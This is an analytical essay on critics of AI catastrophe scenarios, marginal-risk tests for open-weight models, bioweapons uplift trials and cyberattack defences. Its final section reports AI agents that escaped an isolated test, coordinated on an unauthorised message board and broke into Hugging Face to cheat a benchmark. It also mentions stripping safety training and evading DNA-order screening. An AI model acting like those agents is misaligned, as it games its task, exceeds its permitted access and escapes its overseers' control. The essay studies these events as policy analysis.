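# Critics of AI catastrophe scenarios: Bender, Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor on present harms and marginal risk

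## Who the critics are and what they object to

Critics of catastrophe scenarios object to organising debate and policy on artificial intelligence (AI) around a large future disaster and the question of which one will come first (the catastrophe framing). The disasters usually discussed are an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack and a machine that slips out of human control. The best-known critics form two groups. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the sociologist Alex Hanna and their collaborators (the ethics critics) reject the premise that AI systems are becoming powerful agents. They focus on present harms, meaning injuries that AI systems, or people using them, already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest and sexual deepfakes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (the normal-technology authors) think AI is powerful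 and expect people to misuse it. They ask how much danger a model adds to what already exists, which they call its marginal risk, and where defences would work best.

### The pause letter and the reply

The ethics critics set out much of their case in a March 2023 dispute over an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also asked for more lasting measures, including dedicated regulators, tracking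 of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed it.

The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The institute cited several works in support, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability, without understanding them. The paper argued for research directions other than ever larger language models. Its four authors did not welcome the citation. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated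 systems. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Fox Business, in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, quotes them endorsing several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. Wertheim's *AI as Symptom and Dream* recounts their further complaint that the letter addressed none of the harms on their own list: worker exploitation, an explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This is too strong on synthetic media, since the signatories worried about machines flooding information channels with propaganda. The complaint does hold for worker exploitation, because the letter mentions jobs lost to automation but not the people whose labour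 goes into the systems.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that citing someone means claiming their support only for the sentence in question. This is an odd defence, because that sentence was about human-competitive intelligence, which the four authors consider imaginary. The institute answered the charge of neglect better in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), where it acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as harms that merit work, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive".

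Because the remedies overlapped so much, the quarrel was largely about how to describe the thing that needs regulating. The four authors objected in their reply that talk of digital minds "misattributes agency", when accountability belongs to the builders (passage reproduced by the blogger Axbom, 2023). Gebru still argues this way. When AI companies reported in 2026 that their agents had "gone rogue", she asked in a WIRED interview whether a bridge can decide to collapse, and said that after a collapse people ask who built the bridge so badly (lines copied out by the Mastodon user Moskovitz, 2026). This is a good argument about responsibility, but it leaves open how much damage the bridge can do, which an engineer who believed that a structure might kill thousands would also want to know.

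### Four separate claims

Four claims recur in the ethics critics' writing: the evidence for catastrophe is thin, present harms deserve priority, talk of doom distracts from those harms, and such talk serves AI companies. Both the critics and their opponents tend to treat these as one claim, but a person can hold any of them without the others, and they need different kinds of support.

Bender and Hanna are the bluntest about evidence. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they call the evidence for the scenarios of doomers, who expect AI to end in disaster, thin, then add "we'd say even nonexistent". *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) recommends the book to anxious readers. Bender and Hanna also deny that doomers are opponents of boosters, who expect AI to bring abundance. They say both groups believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous,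 powerful and, if humanity handles it well, beneficial. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the pause letter also cited, gave a common answer to doubts about evidence in a Reuters story carried by Fox Business. He said it is practical to take account of events that look unlikely but would have dire consequences. That argument works only if somebody can give a reason to put the probability above zero, and Bender and Hanna find no such reason.

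Whether present harms deserve priority is a question about values as much as evidence. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru told the podcaster Gil Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. By her account, Musk replied that climate change would not kill every single human, but AI could. Mitchell gives priority to harms that people already suffer and Musk to the worst possible outcome, so data about today's systems will not settle their disagreement. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whom the pause letter also cited, doubts that present and catastrophic harms can be separated so neatly. She argued that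 AI well short of human intelligence can already influence decisions on climate change and nuclear war.

The claim about distraction is stronger, because it requires that attention to future disasters reduces attention to present ones. The four authors made it in 2023, when they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with a fantasised utopia or apocalypse. Some people outside their camp agree. The AI researcher Gary Marcus signed the pause letter, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he complains that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse. Researchers can help test the claim by measuring whether people who hear about extinction come to care less about discrimination.

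Gebru is the most persistent advocate of the claim that talk of AI doom serves AI companies. In October 2026 she told Democracy Now!, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it should restrain. She argues that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". Instead, they market those systems as all-knowing and superintelligent, and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing law. She implies that the marketing helps the lobbying because such an extraordinary product would seem to need its own rules. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports that two days before the interview, Musk, Amodei and other executives had joined President Trump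 at the White House to sign a set of voluntary safety standards.

The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout gives the most easily checked support for this argument. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), she lists what AI companies requested while they warned of mass destruction: immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and federal pre-emption of state laws. Gebru's own account of motives is weaker because it fits opposite outcomes. She told Duran that the companies were amplifying the rhetoric with stock listings and defence contracts in mind, but also that they now use it as an excuse not to list.

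A speaker's interest also does not settle whether a warning is true. Goudarzi (2023) reported in May that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor, also signed it. The pause letter called for liability, which Gebru accuses the companies of dodging. Her argument counts against particular laws that companies favour, but it does little to weaken the scenarios themselves unless Bender and Hanna are right about the evidence.

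### Where the two groups part

Bender doubts that "AI" refers to anything definite enough to have a future. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the term to a 1955 grant proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer project at Dartmouth. She argues that they needed one label for a varied set of problems, and one that would set them apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. People now apply the label to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces or generate text. Bender sees this grouping as part of the sales pitch, because a single thing that did all of this would seem able to learn flexibly. In fact, she says, these are separate systems, each built for its purpose. She is plainly right about chess and proteins. Her description fits large language models less well, because the same model can produce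 translations, essays and computer code.

Narayanan and Kapoor make that growing generality part of their theory. In an April 2025 essay, they describe computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a machine to do something new. They call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. Such technologies transform societies slowly, because firms must first turn new methods into products, and people and organisations must then change how they work. Factory owners saw few gains from electricity for decades after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarise the thesis as a long causal chain between AI's capabilities and its effects on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people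 deploy a system, so there are many points at which to intervene, and they expect this to remain true even if AI begins to improve itself. Anyone who thinks a capable enough system could get round those outside limits on its own will reject the thesis at this step.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls one version of AI catastrophe speculative, without claiming that catastrophe is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when its true value may be zero and further observation or research could settle the matter. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, so the true probability without intervention was 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which further observation removed. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because an analyst's estimate of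 a 10% risk in the next decade mostly reflects how events might unfold, which observation can't settle in advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the term "speculative" to catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against the intent of its makers or users and causes a disaster. The usual example is a system told to make paperclips that seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that a system which took orders so literally would fail at small jobs long before anybody trusted it with large ones. To the worry that an AI might behave well under test and badly later, they reply that deception is an important engineering problem that developers already test for. Both replies depend on organisations being careful about what they deploy. The asteroid comparison also makes their case look stronger than it may be, because astronomers knew exactly which measurements would settle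 the question, and nobody has an equivalent for misalignment. Still, a risk that is speculative in this sense is a reason to do research, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund it.

The label does not cover the risk of people using AI to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of bioweapons real and expect terrorists to find some use for language models, as they do for the internet. But they oppose responding with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. They instead favour resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source.

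Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities are close to those of the ethics critics, but for different reasons. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, then entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance, inequality and the erosion of democracy matter far more than the catastrophic risks, because those harms come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. Their case would weaken if that forecast about AI proved wrong, whereas Mitchell's case for putting active harms first does not depend on any forecast.

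### The distance in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved away from the ethics critics' main subject. Their earlier book and newsletter, both called *AI Snake Oil*, dealt with AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, after their essay, and announced a shift from present-day and near-term effects to the medium-term future. They also warned that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, citing the harmful effects of flattering chatbots, which they said had surprised most observers.

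Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) went further in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and organisational habit, that slow its effects. Many AI chief executives score high on power and low on bottlenecks. They remark that some of the industry's strongest critics do too, and that these critics want to keep society safe mainly by slowing the technology. Bender and Hanna also treat these two groups as two sides of the same coin. Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves high on both axes and expect AI to keep improving quickly. They even take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in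 their first tests. Bender and Gebru, who deny that AI has this transformative power, would fall in the lower half of the chart. Kapoor and his co-authors put people there who treat existing institutions as fixed and who obstruct progress when they make preserving those institutions a goal in itself.

Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, answered from roughly that position two weeks later in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). She asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and denies that AI has started to work as advertised. She also criticizes doomers, who in her view exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. She objects to "normal" because it presents the technology as the next step in progress, when the corporate and military interests behind it chose that direction. She allows that her reading may be ungenerous, and in one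 respect it is, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future and had said a year earlier that they did not mean "normal" in the sense of "mundane". The rest of her objection stands, since Kapoor and his co-authors cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, as a case of the status quo blocking progress. Watters argues that people can refuse a technology without needing an excuse.

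## Biological weapons and open-weight models: how much risk does a model add?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to nonproliferation depends on how much risk a model adds, which has to be measured. If a model helps a would-be attacker little more than a search engine does, keeping it from the public prevents little harm. The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess the risk that such models add. Narayanan is the last of the paper's 25 authors.

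### The six-step test

They argue that open models differ from closed ones in five ways. More people can get hold of them. Users can customise them more deeply, including by training away the developer's safety behaviour. Users can run them on their own machines, without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot withdraw a model after release, because copies remain. The developer also cannot see or moderate how people use the model. These same properties bring benefits. For example, a hospital can keep its patients' records in-house, and outside researchers can study how a model works.

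To find out whether these properties make a particular kind of misuse worse, an analyst goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of that, given those defences.
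5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and his co-authors scored seven earlier studies this way, one for each kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. On biological weapons, they scored Gopal and colleagues (2023), who clearly described the threat of untrained people obtaining and creating a pandemic pathogen, but did not analyse how such people would fare without an AI model or compare the model's answers with what is already on the internet. Kapoor and his co-authors added that an incomplete study may still be right.

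They judged the marginal risk low for automated bug-finding in software, thought the research on biological weapons too thin to tell, and called the risk considerable for sexual deepfakes. People had made such images for years with Photoshop and face-swapping programs, but open image models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person, and users easily bypass the filters. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so the authors thought it generally infeasible to stop their circulation. They recommended action against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them.

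So the test can show that a model adds risk, and that result need not lead to nonproliferation. But the test is easiest to apply to documented harms, and there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics. The authors acknowledge that their framework does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, and they left AI takeover scenarios out of the analysis.

### What a small increase can mean

How much a percentage increase in risk matters depends on the damage an attack would do. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a successful biological attack in a given year is 1 in 100,000, and that a new model raises it by 50%, adding a 1 in 200,000 chance. If the attack would kill 20 people, the model adds 0.0001 expected deaths a year, or one every 10,000 years, which is too few to justify regulation. If the attack would start a pandemic that kills 20 million, the model adds 100 expected deaths a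 year.

Small increases also compound. Suppose (again, these figures are invented) that ten models come out in turn and each raises the risk by 10% over the one before. A reviewer who compares each model with its predecessor sees only a 10% rise each time, but after the tenth release the risk is 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. In the pandemic case, expected deaths would rise from 200 a year to nearly 520.

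### What the uplift studies found

Researchers have tried to replace invented figures with measurements of uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's performance at a harmful or related task. In a study from early 2024, the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning some to use the internet alone and others to use a language model as well. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three), as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. An OpenAI study from the same period also found that a model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. These results are now dated, since RAND tested models from the summer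 of 2023.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The post's author then helped run a trial of whether such knowledge lets novices do real laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly split 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two roughly equal groups. One had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus.

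Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. That group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

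Active Site, which ran the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". I would not conclude more than that, and neither does Active Site. The group had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

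The results for work at a computer are very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices hard problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. They also beat experts, who had the internet but no models, on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did even better on their own, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. The exact multiple is uncertain because only ten people worked through the written and multiple-choice questions and everybody knew whether they had a model, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to fully explain it.

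*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares these two results and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials of novices will miss this. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. They illustrate the fifth property of open models, since Anthropic could not have seen what these scientists were doing if the model had run on someone else's computer. They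 do not show how much Claude helped.

The largest of the recent planning studies found little uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, collected attack plans from 527 non-experts in four fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants had the internet, some had an unreleased model, and some planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had been made with a model's help. The researchers called uplift material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. The model gave no material uplift in biology, where the effect was the smallest of the four. It did give material uplift in the radiological field, but the researchers reported that it no longer crossed the threshold after changes to its training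 and filters. The threshold is high, so the model could still have a smaller but real effect in biology.

Newer work suggests that the laboratory result is already becoming outdated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from Active Site's trial. In one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as making the right choices at a preparatory step on the computer. Only 12 of them succeeded at the bench, which looked like a shortage of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone to the bench with choices that could have worked, which raises the success rate there from 21% to as much as 41%. They attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find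 more uplift.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind that reanalysis with RAND, also doubt that inexperience was ever much of a safeguard. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from end to end, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

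### How laboratories use the test

AI companies now cite marginal risk when they release open weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company Thinking Machines reports that outside testers found nothing in its Inkling models that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a fuller example. Before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, the company rated the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited". By the company's definition, such a model does not materially shift the offense-defense balance (whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more) or expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Part of the evidence was a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological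 weapons task. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. An expert then scored the plans.

The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because no group worked with the internet alone. It does offer some weak evidence that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3, which is all that the company's version of the test requires.

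The company also reports that Beam refused about 63% of the most dangerous requests in one biology benchmark, more than 11 of the 12 other open models it tested. Refusals offer less protection in an open model than in a closed one. Thinking Machines warns that users can remove an open-weight model's safety training, so refusals are not a durable safeguard.

### Objections to marginal risk

The marginal-risk test can make a lack of evidence of danger look like evidence of safety. Kapoor and colleagues advised policymakers to consider further intervention once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown that marginal risks are significant. With open weights, that evidence may arrive after thousands of people have the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes the opposite presumption, with a tiered approach in which decisions about openness depend on demonstrated safety.

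A defender of the test can reply that Kapoor's group never treated a gap in the research as reassurance. They called for independent research to fill it, and trials since then have begun to do so. Restrictions also have drawbacks, and a developer can hardly prove that a general-purpose model is safe against every possible misuse. I find this persuasive for harms that society can absorb while it learns, such as a wave of scam emails, but much less so for a pandemic, because the first clear evidence of the risk could be the pandemic itself.

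The second difficulty is that the baseline drifts, as in the invented series of ten releases. Reflection AI's own results show how this could happen. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 open models scored between 48% and 61%, while the reference score for human experts was 31%. Beam came first by less than half a percentage point, so it adds almost nothing to the other 12. The 13 together might still add a good deal compared with having no such models, but a test that always uses the latest release as its baseline will never measure that combined effect.

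The 2024 framework does not require that baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow others, including hypothetical ones, and a reviewer could hold one fixed. Hong and colleagues, for instance, compared models with the internet alone. A company might still argue that withholding a model prevents nothing when people can already download an equally capable one. This is true of each company individually, but every company can make the same argument, so someone other than the companies has to track the total added risk.

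Rare disasters are harder to study, because no trial of 153 people can observe an event with odds of 1 in 100,000. It can only measure how well people perform some of the tasks involved. Even for those tasks, the range that Hong and colleagues estimated, 0.74 to 2.6, includes both no effect and a 50% increase. If success at those tasks translated directly into successful attacks, the trial could not distinguish between zero and 100 additional expected deaths a year in the invented pandemic case.

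One answer is to combine trials with forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. This connects a laboratory result to the outcome people fear, but it is still only an opinion. Forecasters had also overestimated the original trial's result, expecting 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks when only 5.2% did. Another answer is to strengthen defences that would help whatever the true risk is.

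### Nonproliferation or resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan developed that second answer in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers are abnormal, because capabilities emerge that even the developers did not foresee. He thinks this justifies extraordinary regulation of what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

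Since Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", they proposed three features of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, restricting activity because of harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. It restricts the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool others might misuse. And it uses emergency declarations or executive orders to bypass the normal process of government. An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Limits on open-weight models would have the first two.

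Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such limits would achieve much. Nuclear nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months. Open-weight models and paid access to closed ones keep the gap between the best models and what the public can use to "at most a few months, not years". A government that wanted to delay public access for longer would have to license releases, restrict open weights and perhaps control access to capable closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan expect these demands to grow with each new capability. They compare them with the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which would have held back the technology that now secures online banking. Court rulings and executive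 action eventually rolled those restrictions back.

They accept some controls. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they would put most of the effort into resilience. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply practical know-how, and governments can make each of these harder. The essay proposes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of access to dangerous materials, and AI tools that assess how risky a new compound is. It also suggests asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use language models.

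This is the best part of their case, and it is compatible with restrictions on models, but the safeguards need work. In a computer-based test of evading DNA-order screening, the best of the open models that Reflection AI tested averaged 46%. The test covered only ten sequences and involved no real orders, but it suggests that AI may weaken the screening that Kapoor and Narayanan want to rely on. Gounder points to existing gaps in that screening and in federal rules on risky research. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and they say it has too many veto points to coordinate the agencies involved. Both a delay of a few months and the freedom to release models are worthwhile only if somebody uses them to strengthen the defences.

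## Cyberattacks and the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over nonproliferation has the most precedent in computer security, where defenders have dealt with automated attacks for decades. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be a brittle defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model lacks.

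### The argument for downstream defences

Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password or opening the way to malicious software. An attacker who uses AI to get into a large company might go through four steps:

1. Scan social media profiles for personal information.
2. Pick out employees who have posted such information publicly.
3. Write each of them a personalised message.
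4. Use the passwords they give away to exploit their accounts.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. A recruiter might do the first two and a marketing department the third, though the claim is harder to defend for the last. The harm comes from combining the tasks, and only the attacker's program, which passes the results of each step to the next, contains the full sequence. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or phishing. The developer could make the model refuse all such requests, but that would block legitimate users. The developer could also give the model far more information about each user, but that would create a new store of personal data for attackers to steal.

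So Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be downstream of the model, where the attack arrives. Filters can scan incoming email, browsers can block malicious websites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and employers can train their staff. Defenders developed these measures over decades against human attackers, and the measures work whether a person or a model wrote the email. Refusals still have some use in this scheme because they deter casual attackers.

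Defenders can also use the same tools as attackers. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare language models with older programs that find bugs automatically. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see which make it crash. For years these programs have found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders had better access to their own systems and could fix what they found. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models, which build on decades of such tools, should need extraordinary restrictions when society has already adapted to the earlier jump in bug-finding ability.

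They admit that the earlier jump was painful. Attackers briefly had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the offense-defense balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

The comparison also leaves out what happens after a flaw is found. When a fuzzer reports a crash, a person still has to work out whether the flaw matters and what an intruder could do with it. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, can do that work too and then break into the system.

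### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose model the agents used. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

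Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the safeguards it uses in public products. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test environment, but the models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

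Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, put the number of agents in the hundreds. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, with the agents coordinating on an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI also found that its models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

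The known damage was modest. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. It rebuilt the compromised machines. At the time of its announcement, it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model.

Hugging Face's response supports much of the 2025 argument. The company first noticed the attack through a language model that sorts security alerts, and its staff used other models to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. But when they sent records of the attack to leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The same lack of context that helps the attacker in the phishing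 example hurt the defender here. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The incident also exposes a weakness in the phishing example, where the attacker's program links the steps and the model is given only one at a time. Here the agents linked the steps themselves, on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could see the whole pattern. After the breach, OpenAI said it had added monitoring that assesses an agent's full sequence of actions. The policy scholar Stephen Casper told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that he was surprised it had not done so before. When agents run on a developer's own servers, the developer can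 have much of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor thought was missing. This doesn't help against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

### Hype, blame and capability

Bender and Hanna treated OpenAI's announcement as hype. In an August podcast episode about it, they put "cyber incident" in quotation marks and accused some media outlets of helping Sam Altman promote the idea that the singularity, a point at which AI progress runs away from human control, had already begun. In September, Bender and colleagues offered a reading list to keep people grounded through "this hype hurricane and the next". It includes an article by Eryk Salvaggio that, they say, dispels the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment".

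They have a point about the language, since OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused", a word for a person's state of mind. But a marketing motive cannot explain the breach, because the victim announced it first, without knowing OpenAI was involved. The podcast also ridicules claims that mathematics has turned into consciousness, but neither company's account depends on such a claim.

When Gebru asks whether a bridge can decide to collapse, she accepts that something went wrong and is asking who is responsible. In the lines Moskovitz copied out, she also mentions the permits a bridge builder needs. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, similarly told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue, since it did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what the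 company intended. Breaking into another company was not an acceptable way to pass a test. Whether or not the agent went rogue, Gebru is right about who should answer for the break-in, because OpenAI chose to run the test without its usual safeguards. Casper also thought that OpenAI had neither isolated nor monitored the agents particularly well.

Whether OpenAI is to blame is a separate question from what its models can do. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security start-up, told Stokel-Walker that the industry had run tests like this for years, but that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems. If he is right, the same carelessness would have done little harm a few years earlier. An official deciding whether to grant one of Gebru's permits would need to know about that change. Her description of AI products as "faulty, unreliable systems", which Democracy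 Now! quotes, only partly fits this case. The agents were unreliable at staying within limits but very good at breaking in, which is more dangerous than unreliability alone.

Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, compares the breach with the worm that a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released in November 1988. The worm copied itself from machine to machine and within a day had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had lost control of the worm but was still to blame for it, and people could see both without believing that it had a mind.

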